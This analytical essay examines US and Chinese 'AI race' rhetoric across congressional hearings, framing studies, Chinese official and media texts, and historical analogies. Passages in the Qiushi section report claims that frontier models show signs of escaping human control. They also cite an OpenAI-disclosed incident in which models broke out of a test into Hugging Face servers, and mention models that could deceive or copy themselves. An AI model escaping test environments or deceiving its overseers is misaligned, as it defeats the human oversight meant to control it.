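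Competition with China appears within the third theme. Coons was worried that China was building Communist Party values into its AI and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies. Dally wanted to preserve the American lead. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, warned against copying China's approach to regulation. He treated China mainly as an example of bad regulation rather than as a competitor that might win.

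Leach argues that such comparisons made light regulation seem American and stricter rules seem foreign. The quotations support this reading, but she doesn't report how many statements fell under each theme, so it is unclear how much of the 15 hours concerned China. She also set out to find industry-dominated ideas of the public interest, and another reader might have noticed different themes. Every senator she quotes is a Democrat, so the study can't show whether the parties differed.

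### How a hearing's title and witnesses matter

The majority party usually chooses a hearing's subject and most of its witnesses, and both affect how much race language the transcript contains. *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025) was a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. With that subtitle, and with "Strategic Competition" in the committee's full name, a witness could hardly avoid the subject of a race. Beall (2025) told members that they were probably "numb" to headlines about an AI race with China, then argued that there were two such races, one of them for commercial dominance.

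The witnesses at the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) were two former deputy national security advisers and an economist. They would probably have said much less about China at the Senate hearing on journalism. The same person can also face quite different questions at different hearings. A witness from the R Street Institute, a think tank, testified at three House hearings on AI within three months, one about competition with China, one about federal and state regulation, and one about the government's own use of AI.

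Comparing Leach's hearings with these later House hearings would show an increase in race language. That increase could reflect a change in how politicians think, Republican control, the switch from the Senate to the House, or a committee whose whole purpose is competition with China.

### A phrase that both parties use

In April 2026, Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* described the idea of a race with China as a favorite of both Republicans and Democrats. It quoted Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, who worried in January that the phrase had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies lay behind it.

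Members of Congress used the race to support different strategies. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, thought China's new coal plants had brought the United States close to losing, and wanted more American coal production. Brett Guthrie, another Kentucky Republican, said the United States was in an AI arms race while his committee was considering a bill to waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, said the Trump administration was giving up American advantages by allowing chip exports to China, and wanted tighter controls. The disagreement didn't strictly follow party lines, since the Republican chairman of Meeks's committee presented a bill on tracking exported chips as a way to win the arms race.

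Other Democrats have made similar appeals. On 27 January 2025 the party's Senate leader, Schumer (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, responded to DeepSeek by warning that the United States would fall behind unless Congress took the lead, and used the warning to promote bipartisan AI legislation. In November 2025 Coons, who had talked about open societies in 2023, and the Republican Tom Cotton introduced a resolution on preserving American dominance in AI. *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) quotes Coons as saying that American prosperity and safety depend on winning the AI race. His language seems to have hardened since 2023, though a senator also tends to use stronger words in a press release for a resolution than in a question to a witness.

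These examples show that both parties use race language, but not how often each does. Roll Call was writing about the phrase, so it quoted people who had used it. It also traced the idea to the fall of 2016, when Ted Cruz, then chairing a Senate subcommittee, warned against ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia. One early example is little evidence of how common such warnings were then.

### What researchers have counted

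No one seems to have published a count of AI race language in the Congressional Record, hearings or presidential speeches by party and year. The closest work is a study of tweets, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, in which Schiff (2024) used dictionaries to find three frames in messages about AI from 2017 to 2019. His competition frame covers rivalry between countries, mainly the United States and China, so it is narrower than CSET's. The table gives each frame as a share of all AI messages or articles, and one text can contain several frames.

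| Source | AI texts | Competition | Ethics | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets by members of Congress | 1,477 | 13% | 28% | 28% |
| Tweets by the public | 4,895,518 | 4% | 5% | 19% |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 69% | 68% | 90% |

The share of AI tweets by members of Congress that mentioned competition rose from around 0% at the start of 2017 to around 25% at the end of 2019. The share that mentioned ethics rose faster, from almost nothing to about 50%. Race language therefore became more common in Congress while its share of AI coverage in CSET's newspaper data fell from the 2015 peak. The congressional figures come from only 187 tweets, about one a week, but they are the best available evidence of a trend in Congress.

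The 69% figure for The New York Times is hard to believe as a measure of race language, because Imbrie and colleagues found their competition frame in only about 3% of the newspaper's AI items. Schiff's method flags an article if a keyword appears anywhere in it, whereas Imbrie and colleagues required a keyword close to a mention of AI. A long article is more likely than a tweet to include a word about competition, so the table can't show that the newspaper was more interested in the race than Congress was.

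Schiff also tested whether the public or the newspaper influenced Congress. When the public's tweets about AI and innovation increased by a typical large amount, tweets on the topic by members of Congress rose by about 20%. He found no significant influence from either on tweets about competition, and suggests that politicians may listen to experts on geopolitical questions. But there was about one competition tweet a week, so a real influence would be difficult to detect.

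The study does not report a party split in its main results, and the evidence on party differences is mostly indirect. *Framing AI Regulation in Congress* (Listokin, 2026) examined hearings and floor debates about the proposed ban on state AI laws. Republicans emphasized competitiveness and national security, while Democrats emphasized privacy, equity and child safety, and objected to the procedure. The published abstract gives no numbers, and the debate was about regulation, on which the parties were already divided.

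The forum post *What Washington Says About AGI* covers all of Congress, but less reliably. Its author had one AI model search for each member's statements and another score how much China motivated the member's views on AI. The author calls the scores noisy, and the search found no substantial quotes for 151 members. Members of both parties often mentioned China, and the most conservative members were the most likely to focus only on China. The post also names 21 members who seem to take AGI seriously. Judging by its descriptions, six of the ten Republicans among them were mainly concerned with winning or losing the race, compared with one of the ten Democrats.

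Two other counts cover party attitudes to AI and legislation mentioning China, rather than race language itself. In June 2026, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* found that, among members it could classify, nearly 70% of Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats were generally critical. Keeping pace with China was a recurring Republican theme, but the journalist didn't count it. According to ICAS's *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, Republicans sponsored 337 of the 365 measures mentioning China that members introduced between August and December 2025. Those measures cover every subject, not only AI, and without each party's total number of bills it is impossible to say how much more often Republicans mentioned China.

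*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI in legislation, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports more than tripled between the 2017–2018 and 2019–2020 Congresses. Any count of race language in Congress would have to allow for this growth.

A study of trade policy by Yavuz, Mateo and Dür (2026), *Who Drives the Security Narrative in US Trade Policy?*, shows how researchers could fill the gap. They gathered 69,343 speeches, press releases and other texts about trade from 2001 to early 2025. Because they selected texts by subject rather than by security language, they could measure how common that language was. They used a language model to identify paragraphs that linked trade to security, with an F1 score of 0.88, and adjusted for the length of each text.

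In Congress, Republicans linked trade to security more often than Democrats did. In the executive branch, Democrats made the link more often, mainly because they talked about resilience and economic security. If race language about AI follows the same pattern, a study limited to Congress would overstate Republicans' share of it.

The transcripts for such a study already exist. *CoCoHD* (2024) contains 32,697 congressional hearings from 1997 to 2024, and *C-QUERI* (2025) separates questions from answers to test whether party and majority status affect them. Separating questions from answers would also help show whether members or witnesses mention the race first. Researchers would also need to compare hearings on similar subjects, since a new committee on China could raise the total number of mentions even if no member had changed how they talk about AI.

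## How Chinese official, academic and media texts describe AI competition

Most counts of AI race language cover texts in English. A researcher adding Chinese texts has to decide which Chinese words qualify as race language, and translators can reasonably disagree about that.

### Translating "race"

| Chinese term | Usual translations | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 竞争 (jingzheng) | competition | Covers shops competing for customers as well as rivalry between states |
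| 竞赛 (jingsai) | contest, competition, race | Also the ordinary word for a school mathematics contest |
| 竞逐 (jingzhu) | compete, vie, chase | A translator can keep or drop the sense of pursuit |
| 军备竞赛 (junbei jingsai) | arms race | Literally a contest in armaments, and hard to translate any other way |
| 制高点 (zhigaodian) | strategic high ground, commanding heights | A military metaphor that officials also apply to science and industry |
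| 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng) | artificial general intelligence (AGI), general-purpose AI | Can suggest AI with many uses as well as AI that matches people |

The choice of translation can decide whether a study counts a text. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), writes that the power supply of data centers has become a new battlefield in the 全球人工智能竞赛. "Global AI race" and "global AI competition" are both correct translations. A search for "AI race" would find only the first. A search using the dictionary that Imbrie and colleagues applied to American news would find the second, because the dictionary includes "competition", but its published terms don't include "race" by itself. CSET's human coders would probably have accepted both.

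The sentence is also about companies fighting over profits, so a study of rivalry between countries might leave it out whichever translation is used. Elsewhere in the commentary, Zhou writes that all major countries see AI as a key field for seizing the 制高点 ("high ground") of future development. The term contains no word for racing, but a country that wants the high ground has to reach it before the others. A reader would probably call this race language, but most phrase searches would miss it.

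The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, causes a different problem. According to Transformer, it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests broad use across society. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, the Chinese government promises to explore development paths for it. If the term is translated as "AGI", the government seems to be pursuing the goal that many Americans have in mind for the AI race, whereas "general-purpose AI" sounds more like a plan for useful software. Context doesn't always show which meaning is intended, because Chinese researchers also use the term for AGI in the American sense. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, used it as their first search term when looking for Chinese statements about the dangers of AGI.

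### Military writers and the United States

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a 2025 Lancaster University study by Jinghan Zeng, uses texts in the original Chinese. Zeng searched CNKI, the largest Chinese academic database, for articles with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title, and found 140 from 1988 to 2022, totaling more than 800,000 characters. Military officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of them.

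Zeng reviewed every article and used software to count words and find those that most often appeared next to "USA". Zeng calls this content analysis but describes no coding categories and no second coder. Another researcher could easily repeat the counts of country names, but the conclusions about what the articles' writers think of China's position rest on one person's reading.

Ninety of the 140 articles (64%) mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. By contrast, Chinese officials seldom name it in the national strategies that Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues read. Engineers writing for other engineers presumably need less tact than a ministry whose papers foreign governments will read.

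In these articles the United States is a rival, a standard of comparison and a model to copy. As early as 1988, one author described American software for military decisions and urged China to have "some sense of urgency". Interest stayed low until 2015 and then grew quickly. Zeng links this growth to two American successes. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which many Chinese strategists saw as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo's military potential.

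Chinese authors generally think China is behind. They see AI advancing rapidly in Chinese society but slowly in the armed forces, and some place China behind Israel and Russia as well in putting AI to practical use. Hu Xiaofeng of the military's National Defence University warned in 2016, in Zeng's translation, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might not leave time to do so. Zeng concludes that Chinese authors want to narrow the gap, whereas Americans worry about losing the race.

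Talk of catching up is still race language, since it involves a leader, a laggard and something to lose. Hu's version also has a deadline. The two sides differ in the role each gives itself, which a count of race phrases would not show.

Quotation also complicates the study of Chinese texts. In 2017 Wang Li, who worked for a state electronics company, wrote that "the future arms race is an intelligent race", but he presented this as the belief of the world's military powers, led by the United States. He then argued that China urgently needed to catch up. Zeng quotes the passage twice. The version at the head of the study leaves out the arms race sentence, so a researcher who searched only that version would not find the term.

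The 140 articles are a fairly narrow sample. An article on 智能化战争 ("intelligentized warfare") would not have qualified, because its title contains "war" instead of "military". People who think AI matters are more likely to write about it, as Zeng acknowledges. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that hasty adoption could bring confusion and disorder, are among the few exceptions. Authors at military institutes may have a reason to describe China as backward, since a gap with the United States helps justify more funding. American defense officials have the same incentive. The articles end in 2022, before Chinese strategists had time to assess ChatGPT and before the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

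### Security language for readers at home

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng argues that China's central government has been presenting AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. In the American examples, by contrast, companies and commissions often use the threat of China to persuade the US government.

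Hine and Floridi found local officials copying Beijing's wording, but the officials may have just been obeying, so it is hard to tell whether the persuasion works. Zeng attributes the trend to old anxieties about Chinese technology, the Communist Party's concern for its own security, and tension with other powers. Zeng also warns that the trend could backfire by making the AI industry more inward-looking and nationalistic.

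Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that ChatGPT's success made Chinese policymakers worry about losing ground to the United States and about threats to the Party's ideology and rule. They regulated generative AI at home while also trying to advance it. Only the fear of losing ground is about a race, so counting every Chinese warning about ChatGPT as race language would include many that are about political control. In Zeng's view, DeepSeek then caused similar anxiety in the United States.

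### News and social media

In *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (2020), Zeng, Chan and Schäfer compared articles on People's Daily Online, the website of the Party's newspaper, with articles by public accounts on the social media platform WeChat. (The lead author is Jing Zeng, not Jinghan Zeng.) They used topic modeling and close reading on about 140,000 articles from 2015 to 2018. They expected WeChat authors to challenge the official view, but found that the two sets of articles were similar. Government agencies and technology companies dominated both, and most articles were enthusiastic about AI's economic potential. Topic modeling found no prominent topic about social or ethical questions on People's Daily Online.

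The study doesn't measure race language, and an article celebrating a Chinese company's growth may mention foreign rivals often or not at all. The similarity also has several possible explanations. Censors remove some criticism, and writers who expect this may leave it out. Many public accounts belong to companies that benefit from optimism about AI. Meng (2023) gives some support to the last explanation in *This is China’s Sputnik moment*. Drawing on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang, Meng argues that international business and the Chinese state have come to talk about AI in similar ways.

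A later study, *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Zhang, 2025), found more disagreement in 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutional accounts promoted compliance, while ordinary users expressed a range of emotions and often used satire. This suggests that the agreement on WeChat was partly due to who was writing, though the two studies cover different platforms, years and subjects.

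DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, so at most the last 12 days of posts in Zhang's study could refer to it. Because the study is about ethics, it would also mostly exclude posts celebrating a Chinese victory over OpenAI. No one seems to have published a count of race language in Chinese coverage of DeepSeek, which could show whether the language shifted from catching up to winning.

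Zhou's commentary from September 2026 suggests what such a change might look like. Zhou reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking, and lists tests on which Chinese models beat American ones. Zhou also describes three Chinese companies as having broken through together, but still writes that the gap is narrowing, which implies that China is behind. One commentary can't show how common this is.

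### What foreign readers hear

Presenters on CGTN, China's international television network, have talked in English about an AI race for years. One said in 2018 that China was "eager to join the race to become the world's leading AI power". Other videos present China as equal to the United States or already ahead, and some hosts ask guests why Americans are so afraid. CGTN usually presents the race as one that can have several winners. In one video, a Chinese academic says that no country can ever monopolize AI.

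These examples come from the first 50 results of a search for "Artificial Intelligence" on CGTN's YouTube channel in March 2021. YouTube's ranking affected the selection, so the examples don't show how often CGTN uses race language. CGTN may also adapt its message to different regions. Theseira's *China's Strategic Narratives About AI on YouTube* compares what CGTN tells European audiences with what it tells others.

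Chinese diplomats almost never discuss AI competition at the United Nations. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) coded the themes of 794 Chinese-language documents, mostly speeches from 2024 and 2025. The AI theme overlapped with "development" 165 times and with "hegemony and the West" only seven times. They conclude that AI remains largely detached from talk of rivalry.

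The conclusion looks weaker when what diplomats say about AI is compared with what they say about everything else. The table's middle column gives each theme's share of the overlaps with AI. The last column, calculated from the published totals, gives the theme's share of all coded segments not about AI.

| Theme | Share of overlaps with AI | Share of other coded segments |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 40% | 34% |
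| Governance | 29% | 8% |
| Security | 13% | 24% |
| Society | 9% | 24% |
| Economy | 7% | 8% |
| Hegemony and the West | 2% | 3% |

Chinese diplomats connect almost everything with development and seldom mention hegemony on any subject. AI and hegemony overlapped seven times, compared with about 12 expected at the ordinary rate, which is not a large difference with such small numbers. Governance stands out because it is almost four times as common in connection with AI as elsewhere.

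Diplomats also criticize the United States without naming it. A Chinese speaker told the Security Council in December 2024 that AI "is not a prize for a select few" and opposed "small circles" aimed at particular countries. The speaker was clearly referring to American policy, and rejected the idea that AI is something to win. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło quote the passage but don't explain whether they counted "small circles" towards the hegemony theme, and if they didn't, their figure is too low.

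### Which side's language hardened first

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition*, a preprint from August 2026, covers more than 100,000 Chinese and American documents from 2001 to 2025. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to classify how each country described the other, and tracked the results day by day. The documents are about relations between the two countries in general, so the study can't show when either side began to talk about an AI race.

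The study distinguishes American language that expresses uncertainty about China's intentions from language that expresses conviction that China is a competitor or a "revisionist" power, one that wants to change the international order. Conviction gradually replaced uncertainty, and American language became lastingly adversarial in March 2018. Chinese language did so 14 months later, in May 2019.

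The researchers also found that confrontational American statements predicted later hostile language in Chinese texts, whereas Chinese descriptions of China in terms of nationalism, capabilities or interests did not. This fits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that talk of a rival can create one. It also roughly fits Jinghan Zeng's account of military authors who reacted to American plans.

But confrontational statements could predict Chinese officials' reactions without causing them, because the officials also had US trade measures to react to. In March 2018 Trump announced tariffs on Chinese goods, and in May 2019 the US government put the telecommunications company Huawei on a trade blacklist. If such measures and confrontational statements usually came together, a model that includes only the statements would attribute the effect of both to the statements.

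The order of events also depends on whether Gemini detected hostility equally well in both sets of documents. Chinese officials often write "certain countries" when they mean the United States. If Gemini missed some of these passages, Chinese language would appear to have hardened later than it did. The published abstract doesn't report how well Gemini's labels matched human ones. Even perfect labels would show only when public language changed, and in a centralized system the leadership may have changed its mind well before it let officials say so.

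The dates would be a poor guide to language about AI in any case, because Chinese military authors were alarmed by American plans for AI in 2015 and 2016, before the general turn of May 2019. In the United States, members of Congress were already mentioning competition in a growing share of their tweets about AI in 2017.

### Is the race story mainly Western?

Some researchers think Americans have projected their own idea of an AI race onto China. An article in Transformer makes the most detailed case. China's AI+ Initiative, its broadest plan for AI, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and coping with an aging population, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In People's Daily, the national planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which had a single winner. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that achieving AGI is a "heroic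 narrative" in the United States, and that he doesn't see anything as epic in most Chinese discussion.

The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI, but this is only modest evidence because the initiative is about adoption. An American plan for using AI in hospitals and factories might not mention AGI either. The Five-Year Plan, which also covers research, does mention AGI, though cautiously.

Chinese company leaders are less cautious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In November 2026, the LessWrong contributor jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". American labs share these ambitions. But a company can want AGI without claiming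 that China must have it before the United States, and public Chinese claims of that kind seem scarce.

Chinese texts about technological leadership are easier to find. They include the government's target for 2030, the military authors' warnings and CGTN's talk of joining the race. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* connects Chinese enthusiasm for AI with the "Century of Humiliation" that began with the Opium Wars. On that account, the fear of being second has roots in China's own history and could have arisen without American influence.

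So the claim is probably right about a race to AGI that one country wins permanently, but wrong about a contest for technological leadership.

According to He and Heeks, critics of the race story also say it exaggerates China's capabilities. The military articles support this criticism for the years up to 2022. The criticism was weaker by 2026, because Chinese models were near the top of some rankings.

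### The Qiushi essay on loss of control

On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay that seems to point away from racing. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals people don't expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi's website repeated the passage later that month in an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

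The phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers understand more loosely as a burst of intelligence, which could simply be a period of rapid progress. In English, an intelligence explosion usually means that AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. The rest of the sentence is about AI with goals of its own, which makes the stronger, English sense plausible.

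Wasil and Durgin had already found Chinese warnings about extreme risks from AI. Scientists at Peking University warned that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default, and a draft standard from a national committee told companies to be cautious with models that could deceive people or copy themselves. Because Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their findings show that such views existed but not how common they were.

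In July 2026, President Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" (失控) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls it his first known use of the term specifically about AI. She points out that "controllable" AI has long been a theme of Chinese policy and can mean AI that is under political control, secure against hackers or made in China. She doesn't think the speech shows that Chinese leaders share the fears of international AI safety researchers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) nonetheless reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried researchers at Anthropic.

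People can fear losing control of AI and still want to lead in it. Several American companies warn about the same danger while competing to build the most capable models. Neither Qing nor the extract containing the essay's proposals, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for slowing down. The extract recommends leaving room for innovation, setting safety limits and no longer treating AI as a tool or weapon in a rivalry.

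Qing also accuses "certain countries" of overusing national security as a justification, imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and says that this makes cooperation on military AI and risk assessment harder. Zhong (2026) had been more direct in July, in a commentary on Qiushi's website titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong argued that the American approach pays too little attention to safety and cited as proof an incident disclosed by OpenAI, in which its models broke out of a test and into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. Warnings about a danger to all of humanity can therefore also be a way to compete, in this case over which country looks more responsible.

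State media leave some room for other opinions. In February, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a People's Daily commentator that it was "better to slow down a bit" than to seek quick success with superintelligence. The English version is China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), whose editor's note describes companies across the world as "racing" to develop AGI, without singling out the United States. This is perhaps the closest a state newspaper comes to the American account of an AI race.

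### What outsiders can't infer

Censorship makes silence on a topic hard to interpret, on WeChat and elsewhere, because researchers can't collect posts that moderators have already deleted. The frequency of a phrase in Chinese media therefore partly reflects what editors and censors allow. Publication in Qiushi shows that the Party was willing to print a warning about human survival, but not how many officials believe it. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

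Differences between audiences also make it harder to judge whether the texts are sincere. Military authors wrote about the United States constantly, while diplomats at the UN barely connected it with AI. But the military articles end in 2022 and the speeches begin in 2024, their subjects differ, and each group had reasons to write as it did, so the contrast doesn't show that the articles are sincere and the speeches are for show. The Qiushi essay, although in Chinese, may have been partly for foreign readers, since it came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. In DigiChina's forum, Johanna Costigan takes the main foreign audience of Xi's July speech to be developing countries, not Washington.

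Chinese leaders also make their most important decisions in private. According to Arcesati, Xi gave his most substantial speeches on AI before July 2026 at Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries. Some Americans might therefore suspect that China is racing to AGI in secret and that its public silence means little.

That suspicion is partly right, because silence is weak evidence whenever a racing government would probably be silent too. But silence is still slight evidence against a race, so nobody can reasonably treat it as a sign of one. Suppose, hypothetically, that a government in a secret race would stay silent 80% of the time, and a government not in a race would stay silent 95% of the time. Someone who at first thought the two equally likely should, after observing silence, put the chance of a secret race at 46% (0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95)). How the government uses its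 computing power is likely to be more informative. A state program to build AGI at scale would probably need to centralize computing power, and Transformer found no concerted effort to do so.

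## Sputnik, the Manhattan Project and other historical comparisons

Calling a new AI model a "Sputnik moment" implies a race without using the word. Listeners who know the history will infer that their country has fallen behind and that its government should spend money to catch up. Other speakers compare AI with the Manhattan Project, the space race or the Cold War, and each comparison suggests a different problem and remedy.

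### What each comparison suggests

| Comparison | What happened | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and Americans feared they had fallen behind | A sudden shock shows that a country must catch up |
| Manhattan Project | The US government secretly built the atomic bomb during the Second World War | A secret state program can reach a decisive end point before a rival does |
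| Space race | The two superpowers competed for firsts in space, and Americans landed on the Moon in 1969 | A rivalry for prestige has a finish line |
| Cold War | Two blocs opposed each other for decades | The world splits into two camps, and other countries have to choose |

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Sputnik scared Americans into action because they learned simultaneously that they were behind in rocketry and that rocketry was a critical technology. A rival's success in an unimportant field would alarm few people, and the United States would have less reason to hurry if it were still ahead.

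The Sputnik story also ends well for Americans. *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025) describes an expensive federal crash program, the Moon landing twelve years after Sputnik, and then decades of American dominance in science. Someone who talks of a Sputnik moment may therefore be promising victory if the country responds in time, rather than predicting defeat.

The goal of the space race was less obvious at the time than it seems now. President Kennedy chose the Moon only after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and put the first person into orbit. If the contest had been about reaching orbit, the Americans would have lost. A politician who compares AI with the space race still has to explain what the equivalent goal would be.

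Transformer reports that in a sponsored article in The Atlantic in 2017, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest at least as important as the space race. Ulnicane objects to such language, while others like the space race comparison because the space powers also cooperated. A writer cited by He and Heeks gives the International Space Station as an example. But construction of the station began in 1998, years after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it is better evidence of cooperation after a rivalry than during one.

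### AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment"

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 and Ke Jie, China's best player, in May 2017. On 20 July 2017, China's State Council released its national AI plan. Three days later, Axios reported in *Sunday's technology stories* (2017), under the heading "China declares AI war with U.S.", that the Go defeats had led China to a Sputnik moment. Axios credited The New York Times.

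The Times had spoken to two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. According to Quartz's account of the interview, they thought the defeats had played a role in the plan's ambitions. Two weeks after the plan came out, the think tank CNAS (2017) posted an article that relied on the same two professors for a stronger claim, that the games had galvanized China's politicians to invest. Much of the early American evidence for a Chinese Sputnik moment therefore seems to come from these two unnamed professors.

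In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee writes that more than 280 million Chinese viewers had watched the 2016 games and that the country then caught an AI "fever", although the excitement didn't quite match America's reaction to Sputnik. Lee runs a venture capital fund in Beijing and saw the local reaction to Ke Jie's match. He was well placed to observe Chinese investors, but he also stood to gain from enthusiasm about Chinese AI. Harvard's Belfer Center repeated the Sputnik comparison in 2020 and recommended Lee's book.

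The dates fit the 2016 match better than the 2017 one. The national plan covers everything from voice recognition to Arctic robots, so officials are unlikely to have written it in the two months after Ke Jie lost. In February 2017, before that match, China's economic planning agency announced that it would fund a deep-learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu. Axios reported that the authorities blocked live coverage of the defeats, which is hard to reconcile with Lee's 280 million viewers unless the block applied mainly to the later match.

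AlphaGo clearly impressed some influential people, including the Chinese military authors whose articles Jinghan Zeng collected. But their interest in AI was already growing before the first match, so AlphaGo was probably one of several causes of that interest.

Most of these accounts were for English-speaking readers. The Council on Foreign Relations used the story of the shock in China to argue that the United States needed a surge of focus and funding like the one after Sputnik. It said China had correctly understood the importance of recent progress in AI.

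### Two Manhattan Projects

Sam Altman used the Manhattan Project comparison before OpenAI existed. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the journalist Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Ronan Farrow, describes an email that Altman sent to Elon Musk in May 2015 about a Manhattan Project for AI. According to Marantz, China replaced the Nazis as the rival to beat when the subject was national security, and Google did when it was business. Farrow adds that the contrast with Google let OpenAI present itself as the good guys, which helped it recruit researchers who could have earned more elsewhere.

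The New Yorker reported that by 2017 Altman was telling American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. According to Transformer's summary of the report, one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

That is one official's opinion of Altman's motives, and Altman may have believed what he said. But no one seems to have published evidence of such a program. China's State Council published its AI plan that year, but the plan was public and invited companies and local governments to take part, which is almost the opposite of a secret wartime project.

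In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen cited the Soviet theft of secrets from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, in arguing that American AI laboratories were badly protected against Chinese espionage, Fortune (2024) reported. If he is right, speeding up American laboratories could give China more to steal, so the comparison can support calls for tighter security as easily as calls for speed.

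The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most formal use of the comparison on 19 November 2024. MeriTalk reported that the first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Axios (2025) interviewed two other commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, in February 2025 about how Congress might act on the report.

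Altman had said China had a Manhattan Project, and the commission said the United States should have one. Both asked for federal money, though Altman wanted it for his own company. The commission made its proposal in a public report, so it lacked the original project's secrecy, but it kept the federal funding, the government leadership and the goal of being first.

The Manhattan Project comparison fits the end point less well. The scientists at Los Alamos knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains", which is much harder to verify. A model might beat most experts at mathematics and still be worse than an office worker at some routine task. Two governments could each announce that they had won.

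Speakers who invoke the Manhattan Project tend to leave out that it began partly from fear of a German bomb, and that by the end of the war it was clear Germany had not been close to building one. Supporters of the commission's proposal could answer that nobody in Washington knew this in 1942, and that waiting to find out would have been reckless. Critics could reply that the program outlasted the threat that had justified it, since the Americans finished the bomb and used it after Germany had surrendered.

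### DeepSeek as America's "Sputnik moment"

A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*, reported the remark that made the comparison famous. Andreessen was speaking to the public, not to officials, and the phrase in the headline contains no request. Others at his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, linked the comparison to a response. On 31 January Rampell presented the satellite's beeps as a wake-up call that led to a government crash program. Sinofsky and Casado (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a podcast, asked how founders, researchers and policymakers should act if this was a Sputnik moment.

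Politicians disagreed about whether R1's release called for more AI rules or fewer. David Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which in his view had hamstrung American companies, while Schumer used it to promote AI legislation.

R1 fits the Council on Foreign Relations' two conditions rather poorly. According to He and Heeks, it performed on par with some leading American models, so it showed that the American lead was smaller than many people had thought, not that the United States was behind. Two years after ChatGPT, Americans also hardly needed to learn that AI was important. They were surprised instead by the cost, which Sinofsky and Casado give as an alleged $5.6 million, and by the fact that a Chinese company had built the model despite export controls.

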